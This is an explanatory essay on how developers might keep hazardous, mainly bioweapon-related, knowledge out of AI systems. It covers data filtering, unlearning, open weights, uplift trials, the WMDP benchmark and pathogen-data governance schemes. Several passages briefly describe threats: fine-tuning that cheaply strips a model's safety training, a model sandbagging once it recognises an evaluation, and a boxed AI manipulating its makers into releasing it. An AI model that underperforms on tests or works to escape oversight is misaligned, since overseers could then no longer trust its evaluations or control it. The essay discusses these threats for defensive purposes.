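# Keeping hazardous knowledge out of capable AI systems: drawing the boundary, and what formal verification can guarantee

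## Where an AI system holds information, and where it can be restricted

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. The strongest models can answer questions in most fields that people have written about, and some of those answers could help someone do great harm. Instructions for making a biological weapon are the usual example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

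Hazardous information here means true information whose spread could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An exclusion rule specifies which information a system must not hold or must not reveal. A system has more than one source of information, and whether it obeys the rule depends on which sources it draws from.

### Training data, weights, context and tools

Developers begin by collecting billions or trillions of examples of text, including books, web pages, scientific papers and computer code. During pretraining, the model predicts how each stretch of text continues, and an algorithm corrects its errors by changing its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside its neural network. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens of thousands or more specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of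 examples, to adapt it to a purpose such as holding a conversation or to teach it to decline certain requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) states that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

After training, a model does not use its training data to answer. If a company deleted all of that data, the model would answer exactly as before, because whatever it learned from the data is stored in its weights.

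The weights stay the same from one question to the next, but the context window changes. The context window is the text that the model can draw on while it writes, including the question, the conversation so far, and any document that the user has pasted in.

Tools are outside programs that a model can call, such as a search engine or a company's database. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers developers a *web search tool* that lets Claude answer questions about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text stops. Claude reads the search results in its context window. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026), a survey, treats information in the weights, in the prompt and from retrieval as three kinds of context. In practice the last two overlap. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that software has to paste a retrieved document into the prompt before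 the model can use it. But the store that the document came from remains separate, and its operator can close it.

Engineers distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. A system can reveal information that its models do not know, for example by finding it on the web.

A developer who wants to restrict information can act at any of these points:

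- Data filtering removes text from the training data, so that the model never learns from it.
- Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge.
- Withholding leaves the knowledge where it is and keeps it out of the answers, through trained refusals or a filter between the model and the user.
- Denying access cuts the model off from an outside store, for some users or for all of them.

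### A model that stops at 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a language model, talkie, that they trained on English text from before 1931. That text cannot include the harmless fact that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay first climbed Mount Everest in 1953. If someone asks talkie who first climbed Everest, it may make up a name, but it contains no correct answer to withhold.

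Suppose someone connects talkie to a search tool. The tool fetches a page about the 1953 expedition, the page enters the context window, and the model can copy out the two names, even though its weights haven't changed. If someone then disconnects the tool and clears the context, the model can no longer give the names.

A present-day model trained on thousands of texts about Everest, but instructed not to discuss mountaineering, would also fail to give the names. Its response might look the same as talkie's to the person asking. But this model has the names in its weights, and a cleverly worded question may bring them out.

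The search tool is hypothetical in talkie's case, but Levine and colleagues did test whether the model could use new material in its context. They showed it example programs in Python, a programming language that appeared in 1991 and that no document in its training data could have taught it, and asked it to write new ones. It got a few right, all of them one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For instance, when shown a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models trained on web text did far better. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* found that models that have never read hazardous biology papers can also use them when given the text. These models scored close to chance from memory and much better with the relevant text in the prompt.

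Talkie also shows how hard it is to ensure that a model has never read something. Its makers built a classifier to remove documents from after 1930, yet an earlier version clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the current one has some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Modern text can get in through a wrong date in a catalogue, or through an introduction or footnote that an editor added to an old book. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, then fine-tuned their model on answers that used only words from the historical sources, plus a short list of function words. They still acknowledge that removing all later material from such a collection remains difficult. Their collection has 54 billion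 tokens (words or pieces of words), too many for any team to check by reading.

A model that fails a question may still hold the answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage leading up to the fact and having it supply the missing name or date, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. They checked whether the model could recall the fact by asking about it in several phrasings and in both directions. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but be unable to say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

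GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts by this measure, but they could not reliably recall 25 to 33 percent of them without first writing out intermediate reasoning. Across the models, such reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. The researchers inferred storage from behaviour because they had no access to the weights of these commercial models, so they may have counted some good guesses as stored facts. Even so, one wrong answer is poor evidence that the weights lack a fact.

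### Who runs the model

Some companies let the public use a model only through an app or an interface that other programs can call. The model's weights, which are its trained parameters, stay on the company's computers, and every question passes through those computers. Other companies release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download, run and change. Intermediate arrangements let customers fine-tune a model that they cannot download.

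This difference largely determines which restrictions last. A filter that blocks dangerous answers is a separate program, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out. A refusal is in the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it. Denying the model a search tool achieves little when its new owner can connect one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore requires that any safeguard developers add after pretraining survive fine-tuning by an adversary.

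Data filtering offers better protection, because if it has worked, the model has no stored knowledge for the new owner to uncover. The owner can still train the model on the missing material. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training this takes, and researchers disagree about how much resistance filtering provides. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make that fine-tuning burdensome.

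A company that serves its own model can also withdraw a version after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Even if OpenAI stopped distributing it, existing copies would still work.

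*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that limits on distribution leave a more basic weakness, fine-tuning itself, untouched. It cites an experiment in which researchers broke the safety training of a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, using ten examples at a cost of less than 20 cents. This is a fair objection to treating closed models as safe, but it does less to show that closed and open models are alike. A company can inspect the examples a customer submits, turn the customer away or withdraw the service, and nobody can do any of this once a model has been downloaded.

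Closed weights also stay closed only if nobody steals them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

Controlling access to a model allows one arrangement that open weights rule out. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, suggests that a company could filter dual-use material (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes) out of the training data and keep it in a database that the model can access only when working for a trusted user. A biologist with the right credentials would get the model with the database, while other users would get only the model trained without that material.

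### A knowledge base and a network

Before neural networks became dominant, many AI systems kept their information in a knowledge base, a collection of explicit facts with rules for deriving new ones. For example, a knowledge base might contain the facts that Agadez is in Niger and that Niger is in Africa, and the rule that if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. A program called an inference engine can apply the rule to conclude that Agadez is in Africa, even though nobody wrote that fact down. In logic, the deductive closure of a set of statements is those statements plus everything that follows from them.

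A system of this kind holds the information that Agadez is in Africa exactly when that sentence is in the closure. An engineer who wants to remove the sentence can see that it isn't stored as a line to delete, and that one of the two facts or the rule must be removed instead.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) state in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that there is no way to cleanly identify and delete a specific piece of information from a trained model's parameters, as one would delete a row from a database.

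*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) helps explain why. A network processes text in a series of layers. The researchers gave two models prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which should be continued with "German". They then replaced the signals at Merkel's name in some layers with signals from a parallel run about Bill Gates, and looked for the smallest set of layers that still produced "German". For most facts, this set contained several layers, often with gaps between them, and at least one other set also produced the right answer. The models were fairly small and the answers were one word long, so the exact pattern may not hold in the largest systems. But if a model can retrieve even a simple fact through more than one set of layers, blocking one set doesn't prove that the fact is gone.

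Researchers can still try to list what a model holds by questioning it. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a program that asks a model for everything it knows about one subject, then repeats this for each new name in the answers until no new names appear. Starting from Berlin and keeping to the topic of Germany, one model produced 223,237 statements in just over six days. But the result depends on how the model is asked. The same model gave about 64,000 facts about San Francisco in Spanish and about 51,000 in English. Giordano and colleagues therefore call such a list a "lower bound" on what the model holds.

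The lists also contain falsehoods. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 million statements that the same method had drawn from GPT-4.1 and found that inconsistency, ambiguity and fabrication were major problems. Omissions are worse for someone checking an exclusion rule, because a missing item may be one that the rule forbids.

This affects what anyone can prove about a system. A specification is a mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. Formal verification is a proof, usually checked by machine, that a mathematical description of the system meets its specification. For the knowledge base about Agadez, "this sentence does not follow from the stored facts and rules" is already a specification, and a short program can check it. For a neural network, researchers still argue over what it means for the weights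 to hold a fact. Bengio and colleagues note that commercial AI systems have so far made little use of formal verification.

Anyone who wants to keep hazardous information out of a capable AI system therefore has two questions to answer. How can they write a rule, precise enough for someone to check, that defines what the system must not hold or reveal? And what can anyone prove about whether the system obeys it?

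## What makes information hazardous

Before developers can write a rule about hazardous information, they have to decide what makes information hazardous. The definition given earlier follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which covers true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm".

Bostrom set false information aside because many of the ways it does harm are obvious. The restriction to true information matters for AI systems because models often make things up. A model that gives a would-be attacker a wrong laboratory procedure has not revealed hazardous information, and it may have wasted the attacker's time.

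The definition is also broad. Bostrom's catalogue ranges from the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon to story spoilers. He did not try to estimate how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowing. A developer has to do that, because a rule against every truth that could hurt someone would exclude most of medicine, chemistry and history.

Bostrom sorted information hazards partly by how the information is conveyed. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. A well-prepared developer may need no guidance beyond the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, and sometimes it helps just to learn that somebody else has succeeded. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something that is already public. People who want to do harm have many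 options, so anyone who narrows their search helps them.

A computer program can search a collection of text for a known genetic sequence more easily than for an idea, which people can express in many ways. A list of forbidden facts is no use against an attention hazard, because the harm comes from selecting among facts that are already public. A detailed public exclusion rule may even make things worse, because it would show an attacker which subjects the experts fear most. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, citing Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

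### Facts, skills, datasets and abilities

"Dangerous knowledge" can mean a fact, a skill, a dataset or an ability, and a restriction that works on one may have no effect on another.

A model can store a fact and repeat it in a sentence. It can also describe a skill, but the reader still needs practice to learn it. Biologists use the term tacit knowledge for the know-how that people gain by working in a laboratory, such as how to keep a culture sterile or tell whether cells are healthy.

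Researchers disagree about how much protection the need for tacit knowledge provides. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying on it too heavily, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, use the example of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can master difficult practical chemistry, but it is weaker evidence about growing viruses, which takes different skills.

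A dataset can be hazardous even if no single record is. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report researchers' warning about data that links viruses' genetics to traits such as how easily they spread. A model trained on such data could make dangerous pathogens easier to create. The hazard is in the pattern across many records, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time might approve them all.

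*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of whether AI coding agents can use limited public information to recreate specialised models that predict protein structures or design molecules. AISI built the test because some developers publish only part of how such a tool works, in some cases to limit misuse. If agents can recreate these tools, keeping one private protects less than its developers hoped. An agent would need to be good at programming and scientific reasoning, abilities that developers want their models to have, but it wouldn't need to have memorised the tool.

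### A drug-design program with its goal reversed

Fabio Urbina's company used software to invent molecules that might become medicines. A molecule's score rose with its likely effect on a disease and fell with its predicted toxicity. In an experiment reported in 2022, prepared for a conference on threats to the chemical and biological weapons treaties, Urbina and colleagues reversed part of the scoring so that predicted toxicity raised the score. The resulting hazard did not come from any forbidden text.

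In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates. They included known chemical-warfare agents, although the training data had contained none of these.

Filtering the data against a list of forbidden molecules would have removed nothing here. The software relied on toxicity data that chemists need to make medicines safe, and it became dangerous when someone gave it a different goal. Urbina and colleagues remarked that they could erase the molecules it had generated but not the knowledge of how to generate them again.

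Nobody made or tested any of the candidates, so *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such software, not that the new molecules are toxic. That ease alone is a problem for an exclusion rule that only lists texts or facts.

### Scientists whose work could serve two purposes

Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in which people used Claude for biology that could support a weapons programme. All of them had evaded the company's ban on users in their regions. One user asked for help with a grant application for research on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The work was to take place at a military research institute. Another user took about an hour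 to draft a complete application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Two more worked on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims. Anthropic calls these people working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm.

The orthopoxvirus application shows why the purpose of research is hard to determine. The proposed work would identify which viral genes disable a particular immune defence. According to Anthropic, this knowledge is equally useful for weakening a virus and for preserving or strengthening it. Even a truthful answer about the scientist's intentions might not reveal the work's purpose. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

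Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't easily check them. When it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The remaining case of the five concerned bird flu, and Anthropic judged that Claude had given mainly clerical help. Anthropic does not present the cases as evidence that anyone came close to a weapon, and they would be weak evidence of that. They are good evidence that the same answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another, which a definition based only on the information's content would miss.

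### How much an answer adds

When Claude refused questions, the operators of the platform behind the chikungunya request sent them to a competitor's model. If that model answered just as well, the refusals prevented very little counterfactual harm, which is harm that would not have happened without the answer. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) objects to Urbina's experiment on similar grounds, arguing that the world already has enough chemical-warfare agents without AI inventing more.

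Researchers usually measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. If someone has a probability p₀ of succeeding with their other resources, and p₁ with the system as well, uplift can mean the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁/p₀. The ratio can be large even when the difference is tiny. For example, if a system raises the chance of success from one in a million to four in a million, the ratio is four but the difference is only three in a million.

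Two studies from February 2026 tested models from the same period and got very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biological training difficult questions and programming tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with them, so the novices were not using the models' full ability.

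*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week study of 153 novices working in a real laboratory. Their tasks modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions. Half could use the leading models with safety filters turned off, and the other half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

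The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to succeed, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the results for all the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. At the low end of that range, models would have made success less likely. People with models also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

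One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single model. Another is that the models gave bad advice. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. To the extent that bad advice held the novices back, the trial underestimates how much current models would help.

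Both studies compared the models with the internet, which is a natural baseline. But a model may still help someone by repeating information that anyone can look up. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, points out in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting the information in a single answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing to find them.

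### When the system itself is the danger

In all these cases, a person would do the harm with the system's help. But the "agent" in Bostrom's definition could also be the AI system, and some information is hazardous mainly because the system has it. For example, a description of how a laboratory tests its models is harmless to most readers, but it could help a model recognise a test and behave differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a model that recognises an uplift trial may underperform in it, which would make the model look safer than it is.

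The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a much more drastic restriction in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He suggested that people create machines more intelligent than humans inside a simulated world and study them there before deciding whether to let them into ours. To make the simulation "leakproof", its designers would have to keep the machines from getting out and information about our world from getting in. A system that knew about its makers would be better placed to manipulate them into releasing it.

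Chalmers saw a basic problem with his own proposal. A completely sealed system is useless, because people must at least observe it to learn anything from it, and once they do, it can affect the outside world through them. A very intelligent system might also infer a lot about its makers from its own design and the world they built for it.

In their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the narrower proposal that researchers put more effort into advanced AI that works without models of human preferences, thought or behaviour. One reason they gave was that a system that can predict people is better able to manipulate them. Another was that human judgement is a more independent check on a system that has not learned to anticipate it.

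Keeping knowledge about people out of an AI system is difficult because much of what people want from AI involves people. A system without this knowledge would also struggle to tell which of its plans would hurt them. Even if its designers left out any explicit model of humans, it could learn about them from the tasks people set and the answers they approved. Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal suits a theorem prover better than a language model, which learns from text that people wrote. Even talkie, whose training data stops at 1930, learned from a vast amount of text about people.

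### The WMDP benchmark

Developers who try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model need to test whether they have succeeded, but a public test made up of hazardous facts would spread those facts. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests proxy knowledge, which is harmless in itself but tends to accompany hazardous knowledge. The benchmark, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, each with four possible answers.

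Academics and technical consultants first worked out how an attacker might proceed in each field, then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The team wanted models to keep general knowledge, such as what mitochondria do, and wanted to keep dangerous material, such as instructions for making smallpox, out of the benchmark. It therefore targeted knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. The team also removed sensitive and export-controlled information. The process cost more than $200,000.

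Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. They don't treat a high score as proof of danger, because a model may know many separate facts without being able to combine them into a plan.

A low score also doesn't prove that a model lacks hazardous knowledge. The questions deliberately leave out the most dangerous facts, so reading a low score as evidence of safety assumes that a model without the surrounding knowledge lacks those facts too. This is plausible for a model that was never trained on the field, but less plausible for one that a developer has altered to do badly on these subjects. Li and colleagues intended the benchmark partly as a target for methods that make such alterations, including their own unlearning method, RMU.

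As the test on Wikipedia facts showed, a model's weights can still hold information that its answers don't express. Random guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right. A model that scores far below that is probably detecting the correct answers and avoiding them. A score near a quarter could come from a model that lacks the information or from one that holds it but answers at random.

Li and colleagues criticise other evaluations for testing only a few routes to harm, so a model can score poorly on them and still be unsafe. Their own benchmark covers many more routes, but it is still limited to 3,668 questions, and it tests knowledge better than abilities. For example, it could not have detected the dangerous abilities of Urbina's drug-design software, which could not read the questions.

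## Drawing the line: by topic, item, effect or recipient

The WMDP team could choose its questions one at a time, but a developer's exclusion rule has to cover every document or answer that might come up, including ones nobody has seen yet. The rule can name a topic, list particular items, describe a harmful effect, or specify who may receive the information. Governments and researchers have applied or proposed all four kinds of rule for science, and each misses some hazardous material and covers some harmless material.

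### A topic: atomic weapons

After the Second World War, the US Congress kept the strict secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. According to a history of classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was the first US statute to establish a programme to restrict the spread of information. Its successor, the Act of 1954, is still in force. The US Department of Energy's page *Restricted Data* defines that category as all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is information that the government has removed from the category.

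*Restricted Data* on Kris Yotam's wiki explains that people have read the words "all data" to mean that atomic energy information is "born classified", or secret from the moment it exists, even if no government agency created it. On this reading, a physicist who worked out a weapon design at home from published papers would have produced a secret. Under most secrecy rules, an official would first have to decide that the document was secret.

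This makes a topic rule good at covering discoveries that nobody foresaw, but it also covers far too much. Taken literally, the third part of the definition includes how a power station makes electricity. To deal with this, the Act, published on the government site GovInfo, requires a continuous review and lets officials release whatever they can "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Information on the topic therefore stays secret until officials judge the effects of releasing it.

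An AI developer who filters by topic has no such review to correct the rule. A filter for nuclear weapons also removes histories of Hiroshima and the texts of arms-control treaties. It may keep a paper on precise timing circuits because the paper never mentions weapons, even if a weapon designer would find it useful.

### A list: dangerous pathogens

In 2014 the US government finished a policy on "dual-use research of concern" in biology. The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* reported that the policy covered work on 15 pathogens, including Ebola and avian influenza. Federally funded scientists who studied them had to report potentially dual-use work to their institutions. US laboratories must also register to possess any pathogen or toxin on a separate list of "select agents".

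Two people using the same list will usually agree on whether it covers an item, and a computer can compare a genetic sequence with those on the list. But a list leaves out whatever its writers did not know about. In the autumn of 2019, no list included SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, because nobody had identified it. Altering a listed pathogen enough may also produce one that the list doesn't cover.

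A list can also be too broad if it treats everything about an item alike. A developer who removed every document that mentions Ebola would also remove advice on how to nurse patients safely. The 2014 policy avoided the equivalent mistake by adding a second test, based on what an experiment was likely to produce.

### A likely effect: the 2026 US policy

On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced its dual-use research policies with a Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research. The government describes this as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach", although the select agent rules remain in force. The new policy applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause harm.

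The policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which has to meet two conditions. First, the work must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
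- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

Second, the work must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system. Under the policy, these consequences could include an information hazard.

If one of these outcomes is only a potential result of a project, an independent board reviews the project before an agency can fund it. Under the policy, an outcome is potential if relevant experts would generally expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. The policy sets no numerical threshold, so one expert might draw the line at a 1 percent chance and another at 10 percent.

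Scientists have to make this judgement about their own proposals first, and they can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years if they fail to comply. This gives them a strong reason to report too much or to avoid the subject. ASPR, the federal office for emergency preparedness, claims in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy replaces several subjective ones with "a single, clear standard". The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, disagrees, and says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

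The policy largely keeps the language of a May 2025 executive order, and decisions made under that order give some evidence of what broad wording can catch. Agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of which concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Officials also halted some antibody research that had no direct connection to a pathogen. These decisions came before the new policy and its review board, so the board may do better. In November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for researchers, still showed the suspended work as paused until the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set out its own requirements.

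The policy also doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even if the software designs new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The other restrictions begin when someone proposes to make the agent. Urbina's experiment with the drug-design program would not have violated an equivalent rule for chemistry, because nobody made the molecules.

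### A class of recipients: NTI's managed access

The exception for listed foreign countries and people is a very blunt rule about recipients. The policy bars funding for any life sciences research in a country of concern, whether it is about smallpox or wheat.

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose a finer version for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit. It covers AI tools trained on biological data to make predictions or designs. They sort the tools into four levels of risk and match each level with checks on the user:

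- At level 1, anyone can download the full model. One example is a model that predicts whether two proteins will interact.
- At level 2, users must show an affiliation with a relevant institution or group, for instance through a work email address. This level includes models trained on many kinds of genome that nobody has validated in a laboratory.
- At level 3, users must also prove their identity, show a link to the scientific community and give a reason. Carter and Butchello's example is a model that redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that it evades patients' existing immunity.
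- At level 4, users need a specific project, which the provider checks through grant documents or a colleague. An example is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on their variants.

If the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it through an interface, the checks for levels 2 to 4 each drop by one level, so anyone can use a level 2 tool. The developer can also watch for unusual requests and refuse them.

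Carter and Butchello acknowledge that checks on users' legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions over those at new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. The checks can also pass a well-qualified scientist who intends harm or works for an institution that does. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia academic, adds the practical objection that promotion committees only recently began rewarding open-source software, and most would not give the same credit for a restricted release, which also costs money to maintain.

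A recipient rule can't work alone, because somebody still has to decide which tools belong at level 4. Developers also can't use it to choose what to filter from training data, since filtering removes the material for every user. It can only govern who may use which model, tool or database, as some AI companies' access tiers already do.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026, Science) proposes a scheme that combines all of these forms, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes it in more detail. The scheme sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI system could learn from the data. It lists the kinds of data likely to belong at each level and sets conditions on who may use them. The rules would apply only to newly created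 data.

| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most biological data | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Users with accredited identities |
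| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval for the intended use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of viruses from families likely to cause human pandemics spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

The technical controls accumulate from level to level. At BDL-1 the provider logs who uses the data and why, limits the size of each download, and looks for odd patterns, such as a large download in the week before someone leaves their job. BDL-2 adds physical security keys and hidden marks that help trace a leaked copy. At BDL-3 and BDL-4 the data stays in a trusted research environment, a secure computing facility where scientists bring their programs. Staff check results before releasing them, and the facility should not let anyone export the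 weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. BDL-3 also adds decoy records that reveal an intruder who opens them, and BDL-4 adds facial recognition.

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the classification rules. The lead scientist on a project would classify the data before collecting any. A local or regional committee would then review that decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would review the most worrying types of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. They included deadlines and appeals because NIH committees can take months over a request for human genetic data, and scientists have found it difficult or impossible to challenge a refusal. Unlike the July 2026 policy, the rules would also apply to privately funded scientists.

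Bloomfield and colleagues base the levels on the assumption that a model needs functional data, such as measurements of how each mutation changes a virus, to learn what makes a virus dangerous. They cite early evidence that models trained without viral data do worse on tasks involving viruses. But they acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will reproduce from genetic sequences alone. If models can generalise well enough from sequences, the scheme puts its strongest controls on the wrong data and will need revising.

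### What the rules would have done in January 2020

Scientists shared the first genome of SARS-CoV-2 openly on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how its spike protein attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that much of this research could have fallen under BDL-3 or even BDL-4. The genome itself would probably have been BDL-1, which would have ruled out anonymous downloads.

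Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem. They say that policymakers should remove the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, and their Science article assigns these exceptions to expert panels. But in January 2020 a panel would have had to decide that the outbreak was significant before anyone knew how far it would spread, and it might not yet have met. By comparison, the July 2026 policy on experiments allows up to 30 days for an expedited review. A review that began when the genome was released could have lasted until 9 February.

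The objection doesn't show how large the delay would have been. Restricted data is still available to approved scientists, and vaccine developers would have been among the first to get approval. A small laboratory with a useful idea might still have had to wait. The restrictions could lift automatically for any newly discovered human virus until a panel meets, which would avoid the delay but open the data to everyone during the weeks when nobody knows how dangerous the virus is.

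### From a written rule to a classifier

To apply a rule to training data, developers build a classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories. Typically, people who understand the rule label some examples as hazardous or harmless, and the program learns from these to give any new document a score, say from 0 to 1. The developers then pick a threshold and remove every document that scores above it. A lower threshold removes more of the hazardous documents but also more of the harmless ones.

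A list of words can serve as a crude classifier. The Department of Energy has one for its staff, the *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, to help them notice unmarked nuclear secrets. The booklet describes itself as "not a classification guide", so a suspicious word is a reason to show the document to someone who can apply the actual rule. But a filter on training data often removes the document without anyone looking at it.

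Two numbers describe how well a classifier does:

precision = hazardous documents removed ÷ all documents removed

recall = hazardous documents removed ÷ all hazardous documents

People who write rules want high recall and high precision, even if they don't use these terms. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes risk reviews for biological AI models before anyone trains them. It says the review criteria should capture every model with a substantial risk of misuse (perfect recall) without including many that turn out to pose none (high precision).

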